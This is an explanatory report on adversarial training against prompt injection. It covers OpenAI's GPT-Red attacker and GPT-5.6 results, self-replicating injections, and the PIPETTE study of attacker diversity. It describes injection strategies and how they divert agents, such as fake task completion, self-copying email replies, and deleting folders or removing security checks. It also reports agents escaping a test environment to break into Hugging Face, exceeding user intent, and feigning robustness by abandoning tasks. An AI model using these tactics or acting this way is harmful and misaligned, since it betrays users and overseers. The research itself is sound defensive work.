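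The three versions of GPT-5.6 also rank differently in different tests. OpenAI measured their resistance to known injections in search results and function calls, and TechRepublic reports the results against GPT-Red:

| Version | Success rate of known attacks | Success rate of GPT-Red, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Sol (largest) | 9.0% | 3.77% |
| Terra | 5.4% | 3.32% |
| Luna (smallest) | 10.3% | 2.94% |

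Luna did worst against the known attacks and best against GPT-Red. The scenarios differed, and an attack may sometimes fail against a smaller model because the model cannot carry out the malicious task. AgentDojo's designers had checked for this possibility separately. The gaps are small and give no clear reason to prefer one version for security.

OpenAI's models have become much more resistant to the known attacks over time. In search and function calls, the attacks had a 58% success rate on GPT-5.1. For connectors, which link a model to services such as email and calendars, the rate fell from 35% on GPT-5.1 to zero on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the connector test can no longer distinguish between OpenAI's newer models.

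### GPT-Red as trainer and examiner

GPT-Red supplied the attacks for GPT-5.6's training and for most of its tests. A low score could mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general or that it has learned to recognise GPT-Red's attacks. Splitting the attacks by strength does not show which explanation is right, because both halves come from the same attacker. Holding out the coding tasks is more informative, because it shows that some of the resistance carries over to new kinds of work.

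The human attacks don't come from GPT-Red, but people wrote them in 2025 for other models, and nobody revised them for GPT-5.6. Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 had shown that reusing old attacks can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.6's results suggest the same, though less strongly. In similar scenarios, the old human attacks never worked, but GPT-Red's new ones sometimes did.

GPT-Red can adapt its attacks by querying GPT-5.6, but its weights come from training against earlier models. A harder test would be to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6, or to train a new attacker from scratch, and then measure the success rate again. When researchers did this with the repaired Go programs, new attackers often won, although the old ones rarely did.

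The results also do not isolate GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.1 had substantial safety training but none against such a strong automated attacker, and the drop from 94.8% to 4.1% on fake chain-of-thought is too large to dismiss. But GPT-5.6 is several versions newer and differs in many other ways. The cleanest evidence for the method is still the small experiment with fixed and learning attackers.

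The tests leave out the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its models, and they let GPT-Red query a private copy of the target thousands of times, which most attackers cannot do. Wallace and colleagues therefore expect real attackers to succeed less often. But the tests are easier on the target in one respect, because GPT-Red can place only one message. An outsider could send several emails over a week, each preparing the agent for the next.

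### Where GPT-Red had less practice

GPT-Red has had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks, and the defender's jailbreak results reflect this. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks that adapt over several turns, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers these results provisional because it is still changing the test, but they suggest that hardening a model against injections does little to help it resist jailbreaks.

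OpenAI relies more on other measures there. Classifiers monitor Sol and Terra's internal activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. Before release, OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that work on many different requests. The search has continued since release.

GPT-Red also looks only for failures that an attacker causes, and resistance to planted instructions does not protect against an agent that misbehaves without them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what its user wanted in coding tasks, although it rarely did so. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations escaped from their test environment and broke into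 the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Injections that copy themselves

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a type of attack that had not appeared in its earlier tests. A planted instruction can make an agent carry out a harmful task and also copy the instruction into an email, file or message that it sends. If another agent reads the copy, it could do the same, so the attack could spread between agents like a computer worm.

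In the simplest case, a user asks an assistant to answer an email. The email contains an instruction to reply in a particular language and quote the whole original message, so the reply also contains the instruction. In other simulated cases, agents deleted a folder of reports or removed a security check from a program before copying the attack. Cross notes that OpenAI's examples show one agent making a copy, not an attack spreading through a chain of agents, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations.

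Some of the attackers were models other than GPT-Red. A smaller model trained in the same way, based on GPT-5.4 mini, found the email and file attacks, and GPT-5.5 found a longer one on Slack, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). As with the resignation letter, OpenAI's staff had to think of the harm first. The smaller model did not come up with the idea of copying the injection on its own, because OpenAI had added a goal that rewarded it for getting the defender to repeat the injection where others could read it.

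OpenAI found these attacks in June and has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's training goals. It expects future models to resist these attacks better. The episode shows that once somebody has described a new kind of harm, a standing adversary can generate examples of it, and developers can train the next model on them before anyone has reported a case in the real world.

### Can the cycle sustain itself?

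Wallace and colleagues describe the process as a "flywheel". A more robust model gives the next attacker harder problems to learn from, and that stronger attacker produces better training data for the next model. OpenAI's models have so far become more robust with each release. The company says GPT-6 Astra, a later flagship, is significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The cycle could slow down for lack of failures. An attacker learns by comparing attempts that work with attempts that do not. At a success rate of 0.05%, a batch of 32 independent attempts would contain no success 98% of the time:

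$$0.9995^{32}\approx 0.98$$

MART stopped after four rounds for this reason. OpenAI has some ways around the problem. GPT-Red often has access to the defender's word probabilities, which show whether a failed attack came close. Each new attacker can also start from a more capable model, as GPT-Red did from GPT-5.5, and people can add new goals and scenarios. Injections against agents still succeed around 3% of the time, which leaves plenty of material for training.

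If GPT-Red stopped finding failures, that would not prove the defender is secure, because a different attacker might still succeed. People outside OpenAI also get more capable models, although OpenAI keeps GPT-Red from the public so that nobody can use what it learned in training against other systems.

To show that the cycle works, OpenAI would need evidence that each new model is also harder for attackers outside the cycle to break. A contest in which people attack GPT-5.5 and its successors under the same rules, with the same number of attempts, would measure this directly. The replay of the 2025 attacks does not, because the attackers could not adapt to the model being tested.

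### Outside tests and other laboratories

The published results for GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red come from OpenAI's own tests, and TechRepublic concluded in August 2026 that independent testing was still necessary. Outside testers examined GPT-5.6 before its release, and OpenAI says it dealt with what they found. Penligent, which writes about security testing, points out that OpenAI's claim covers the attacks it received and reproduced, and that variants of them could still work.

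The UK AI Security Institute had tested the previous model, GPT-5.5, for jailbreaks. According to The Decoder, its researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. The result shows how quickly skilled people can get past safeguards that a developer has tested extensively. It doesn't measure resistance to injections, because the test covered only jailbreaks, with which GPT-Red had less practice.

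Other companies use some of the same elements. Wallace and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training by reinforcement learning. Anthropic has also tested Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, with an automated attacker called Shade. SuperAlign gives these success rates:

| Agent | Safeguards | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with limited tools | Off | 200 | 0% |
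| Coding agent with limited tools | On | 200 | 0% |
| Agent that operates a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Agent that operates a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
| Agent that operates a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |

This way of reporting shows what a persistent attacker achieves, which OpenAI's average does not. It also separates the model's own resistance from the effect of its safeguards, which cut the success rate by about a quarter. The same model resisted every attack in one setting and failed in most cases in the other, so a single robustness score would hide the difference. GPT-Red is also least prepared for agents that work through a screen, because it has had limited practice on images.

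Google's programme for Gemini is closer to OpenAI's, but its published attackers were search programs and prompted models with a narrow set of goals, not a model trained to attack across many kinds of task. Researchers at Meta worked on AdvGame, which trains attacker and defender together as OpenAI does, but with small open models. Of the four, only OpenAI has so far described co-training at the scale of a production model.

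## November 2026: why more successful attacks can give a weaker defence

OpenAI's flywheel rests on the assumption that a stronger attacker supplies better training data. In November 2026, He and colleagues tested this assumption while developing PIPETTE, a method for training agents to resist injections. They trained agents on the successful attacks of two existing programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith succeeded more often, but in three of four comparisons the agent trained on its attacks was more vulnerable.

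### How the two attackers learn

Both programs use GRPO to train a language model to write injections, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Against a well-defended target, every attempt in a group may fail, and the attacker then learns nothing from that group.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, dealt with this by training RL-Hammer against an easy target and a hard one together, giving it a partial reward for breaking only one. As the attacker improves against the easy target, it sometimes finds a tactic that also works on the hard one. With one injection per case, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 on InjecAgent, a simple benchmark in which the agent has only two tools.

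PISmith trains against the hard target alone. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, found that plain GRPO reinforces the wording of the first few successes until all the attempts look alike. They track this with entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$. Entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same token and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. PISmith rewards the attacker for higher entropy whenever entropy falls below a set level. This reward is largest when almost no attacks work and shrinks as more succeed. PISmith also gives rare successes extra weight in training. Against MetaSecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections, PISmith's single attempts succeeded 87% of the time on average over 13 benchmarks, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO.

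### Training on each attacker's successes

He and colleagues ran both attackers for 250 steps on 560 pairs of a user's task and a malicious one from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent tasks. They kept the successful attacks and used them to train the target in two ways. In supervised training, the model learns to copy the actions it took on the same task without an injection. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions and earns a reward of 1 only if it finishes the user's task without carrying out the malicious one.

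They then tested each trained agent on 40 pairs of tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that had played no part in the training. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates the markers separating the turns of a chat. The other two were TAP and the search attack of Nasr and colleagues, with about 250 attempts per pair. The last two columns give the highest of the three success rates:

| Attacker | Target | Training pairs broken at least once | Attacks collected | Worst case after reinforcement learning | Worst case after supervised training |
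|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | Qwen3-4B | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | Qwen3-4B | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| RL-Hammer | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | Llama 3.1 8B | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |

The exception is Qwen3-4B after supervised training, where training on PISmith's attacks gave a slightly safer agent. There were only 40 test cases, so each case is 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four differences amount to only one or two cases. The only large difference is for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, where attackers succeeded in 19 cases against the agent trained on PISmith's attacks and in 11 against the other agent.

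If the two results were independent, the standard error of this difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.475\times 0.525}{40}+\frac{0.275\times 0.725}{40}}\approx 0.106$$

A 95% interval for the 20-point difference would then run from about −1 to 41 points, which just includes zero. But both agents faced the same 40 cases, so the evidence depends on the cases where only one of them failed. If the PISmith-trained agent failed on all 11 cases that the other agent failed on, plus 8 more, the split is 8 to 0, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the two agents failed on entirely different cases, the split is 19 to 11, which chance would produce about 20% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for the variation between training runs, which was large in some of the AdvGRPO experiments.

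The study is therefore only moderate evidence that PISmith's attacks made a worse defender. It is stronger evidence that they did not make a much better one, although PISmith broke twice as many of the training pairs on Qwen3-4B as RL-Hammer did, with half as many attempts (16,000 against 32,000).

### Why attackers repeat themselves

He and colleagues suspect mode collapse. Suppose that an attacker knows two strategies. A polite request works 60% of the time, and a fake error message works 50% of the time. If it uses the polite request for a share $p$ of its attacks, its average reward is

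$$0.6p+0.5(1-p)=0.5+0.1p$$

The reward is highest when $p=1$, so training pushes the attacker to drop the error message. The defender then sees thousands of polite requests and no error messages, although error messages would still break half of its tasks.

Wen and colleagues saw this in RL-Hammer. In one training run, the attack model settled on thanking the agent before and after the malicious instruction. In another, it settled on ordering the agent to abandon its original task. The pattern within a run was so regular that someone could discard the model and paste the same opening and closing sentences around any goal.

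Some experiments rewarded the attacker for variety as well as success. One reward used BLEU, a score for how many word sequences two texts share. The average overlap fell from 0.56 to 0.02, and the attacks still succeeded 100% of the time, but the attacker had mostly changed capital letters and swapped words. Another reward compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The attacker learned to start with an irrelevant question, such as why ancient people wore socks to bed but not to the gym, and then give the usual instruction to unlock the front door.

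PISmith's entropy reward has a similar weakness, because a model can raise its entropy by alternating between "please" and "kindly". The reward also shrinks once attacks begin to work, which is when repetition benefits the attacker most. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it in AdvGRPO, the reward made attacks slightly more varied but was hard to tune. Another method kept the entropy steady but didn't change the strategy the attacker used most.

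### Earlier remedies

Researchers had been working on this problem for several years. Rainbow Teaming (2024) keeps a pool of attacks and uses language models to alter them repeatedly. Curiosity-driven red-teaming (2024) rewards the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker a specific goal for each attack and added a reward for diversity based on embeddings.

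Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, found the curiosity reward difficult to balance. Attackers either repeated themselves or wrote varied prompts that did not work. The team instead used a GFlowNet, a method that trains the attacker to write each prompt $x$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

$$p(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z}$$

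$Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. If only two prompts were possible, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, the attacker would write them 60% and 40% of the time, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would push it towards always writing the first. Lee and colleagues trained models to refuse prompts sampled in proportion to their rewards. These models also resisted attackers trained by other reinforcement-learning methods, which supports the idea that varied attacks make better training data.

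GFlowNets can also suffer from mode collapse, especially when the reward is noisy. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) trace part of the instability to $Z$, which the program has to estimate. They compare prompts in pairs because $Z$ cancels out of the ratio $p(x_1)/p(x_2)=R(x_1)/R(x_2)$.

### Paying for new strategies

PIPETTE rewards the attacker for finding a new way to divert the agent, whatever the wording. Its attacker trains as follows:

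1. The attacker writes injections, and the program tries them on the target.
2. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. An injection that combines several strategies gets several descriptions.
3. An embedding model turns each description into a vector, so that similar descriptions lie close together.
4. Sparse dictionary learning finds 32 basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce all the descriptions, with only a few used for each.
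5. For each new successful injection, the program finds the basic strategies that best reproduce its description. A language model grades how completely the top five explain the injection, on a scale that the program converts to run from 0 to 1.
6. The attacker earns extra reward for whatever those strategies fail to explain.
7. Every 25 training steps, the program rebuilds the dictionary. It keeps the earlier descriptions and adds new ones that the old dictionary explained poorly.

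In step 4, the program minimises

$$\frac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_1$$

- $X$ holds the vectors of the descriptions.
- $D$ holds the basic strategies.
- $\Gamma$ states how much of each strategy goes into each description.
- $\alpha$ sets how strongly the program favours using few strategies.

The first term measures the error in reproducing the descriptions. The second adds up the sizes of all the entries in $\Gamma$, which pushes most of them to zero.

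The extra reward in step 6 is

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one, and $E$ is the converted grade. One strategy that PIPETTE learned is to pretend that the user's task is finished and announce the next one. Another is to disguise the instruction as an item on a to-do list. An injection that combines the two in new words would have an $E$ close to 1 and earn almost nothing extra. If the dictionary contained nothing like a fake security warning, an injection that used one successfully would have an $E$ close to 0 and earn nearly the full amount. Failed attacks earn no extra reward, so the attacker cannot profit from original nonsense. Keeping the earlier descriptions also removes the benefit of returning to an old trick, as the spammer of 2004 did.

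### How much of an unseen attack the training sets explain

He and colleagues also used the grade to measure how many strategies each attacker had found. They built dictionaries from each attacker's successes and tested how well the dictionaries explained ChatInject's injections. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising or drifted down after the first 50 steps. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama.

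The decline in PISmith's score shows a problem with the measure. Each dictionary drew on all the attacks collected so far, so the collection could not lose a strategy as it grew. He et al. think repeated attacks may have crowded rarer ones out of the dictionary. The score therefore depends partly on how common a strategy is in the collection. They have not checked the grader against human judgement, and ChatInject is only one family of attacks.

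The agents trained on PIPETTE's attacks were nonetheless the most robust in all four settings. Their worst-case attack success rates on Qwen3-4B and Llama were 20.0% and 10.0%, respectively, after reinforcement learning, and 2.5% and 5.0% after supervised training.

These results don't show that variety was the cause, because PIPETTE also broke the most training pairs (70.54% on Qwen3-4B and 41.07% on Llama) and collected the most attacks (8,299 and 2,112). It worked on 12 pairs per training step, while the other attackers worked on 4. Over 250 steps, it attacked each of the 560 pairs more than five times on average, while the others did so less than twice.

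### Persistent attackers against the finished agents

The complete PIPETTE method adds its own way of training the defender. He and colleagues compared it with other trained defences on the same 40 pairs. These are the success rates with up to 250 attempts per pair for TAP and 248 for the search attack:

| Model | Defence | TAP | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
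| | MetaSecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Built-in training only | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The fall from 92.5% to 10.0% is far too large to be chance. The 10.0% figure is less certain because it is 4 cases out of 40, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. The team chose cases in which fixed attacks had already broken an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the figures come from a stress test and do not estimate the rate over all of AgentDojo.

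The attackers were also fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections, with general instructions that did not mention PIPETTE. Attackers who know the defence may do better, as they did against MELON in 2025. He et al. ran only one cycle of attack and training, without training a new attacker against the hardened agents. They think an attacker that started from the original model might succeed too rarely to learn.

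### The cost in ordinary work

Each kind of training also changed how many of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

| Training method | Source of the attacks | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.9% | 40.2% |
| Supervised | RL-Hammer | 49.5% | 15.5% |
| Supervised | PISmith | 53.6% | 16.5% |
| Supervised | PIPETTE | 58.8% | 29.9% |
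| Reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer | 54.6% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | PISmith | 60.8% | 25.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | PIPETTE | 59.8% | 35.1% |
| PIPETTE's own method | PIPETTE | 64.9% | 41.2% |

Supervised training gave the lowest attack success rates but reduced the agents' ability to complete tasks the most. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15 of the 97 tasks. An agent that can no longer make a payment for its user probably can't make one for an attacker either, so some of its apparent robustness may come from lost ability. Lost ability may also explain part of the difference between 19 broken cases and 11. In that comparison, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks completed 53 ordinary tasks and the one trained on PISmith's completed 59.

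An agent can also look safe by stopping whenever it reads something suspicious. Suppose a user asks for the total of this month's invoices, and one invoice contains an injection. If the agent stops there, the attack success rate is zero, but the user doesn't get the total. Refusing is the right response to a jailbreak, because the user's own request is harmful, but here it would let anyone block the user's work by planting a suspicious sentence.

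Evaluators can detect this by counting how often the agent finishes the user's task during an attack. ChatInject succeeded 0.24% of the time against Qwen3-4B with the PromptGuard detector, but the agent finished 16.2% of its users' tasks, compared with 31.9% without the detector. PIPETTE's agent finished 58.1%, and attacks on it succeeded 1.43% of the time. Of the seven defences Yin and colleagues tested on that model, those that preserved its usefulness were easy to break, and those that resisted PISmith blocked a lot of harmless text.

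Training can encourage an agent to stop, because the reward is 0 both for carrying out the malicious task and for abandoning the user's task. The agent gets no direct information about which mistake it made. PIPETTE therefore trains the agent to check, before acting, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. It also scores each token $y$ that the agent writes after reading an injection:

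$$r_{\text{tok}}(y)=\log\frac{P(y\mid\text{told to ignore the injection})}{P(y\mid\text{told to follow it})}$$

If a token that begins a command to send money has a probability of 0.01 under the first instruction and 0.5 under the second, its score is −3.9 and training makes it less likely. A token that helps with the invoices would have a positive score. On Qwen3-4B, adding these scores raised the number of ordinary tasks completed from 59 to 63, against 60 for the untrained model. The method largely avoided the usual drop in completed tasks, but differences this small don't show that it made the agent more capable.

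PIPETTE still reduces task completion on stronger models. Under TAP, Qwen3.6-27B finished 87.5% of its users' tasks with PIPETTE and 97.5% without it, although the undefended agent also carried out the attacker's task in 40% of cases.

### Success and variety are different quantities

In other experiments, stronger attackers did produce stronger defenders. Bullwinkel and colleagues used a larger attacker and got a model that was safer on most tests, and Wallace and colleagues got their most robust model when they let the attacker learn.

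These findings are compatible with He and colleagues' results if the better attackers also found more kinds of attack. Suppose attacker A has one strategy that breaks 70 of 100 tasks, and attacker B has five strategies that all break the same 30 tasks. A succeeds more often, but a defender that learns to resist every strategy it is trained on will resist one strategy after training against A and five after training against B. Success still matters, because an attacker that never succeeds supplies no training data, however varied its attempts. Once the training data covers a strategy well, more successes with it probably add little.

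Several results fit this explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their larger attacker barely improved resistance to DAN prompts, and suggest its narrow range of attacks may be why. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had practised on and were more prone to mode collapse. Training against many defenders gave OpenAI's attacker more models to break and also made its attacks more varied. None of these experiments changed the variety of attacks while holding the success rate constant.

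A direct test would start with the attacks that He and colleagues have already collected. The easiest step is to cut each attacker's set for Qwen3-4B to 4,282 attacks, the size of the smallest, and repeat the training. If PIPETTE's advantage disappeared, the number of attacks would probably explain it.

A fuller study would pool all the attacks and have people sort them by strategy. Researchers could build four training sets, one for each combination of many or few attacks and many or few strategies, and keep the tasks and the amount of training the same. They would train several agents on each set, then test each agent against new attackers trained against it. To detect a difference like the one between 47.5% and 27.5% four times out of five, they would need about 90 independent test cases per agent instead of 40. They would also have to count how many user tasks each agent finished under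 attack, so that an agent could not score well by stopping work.
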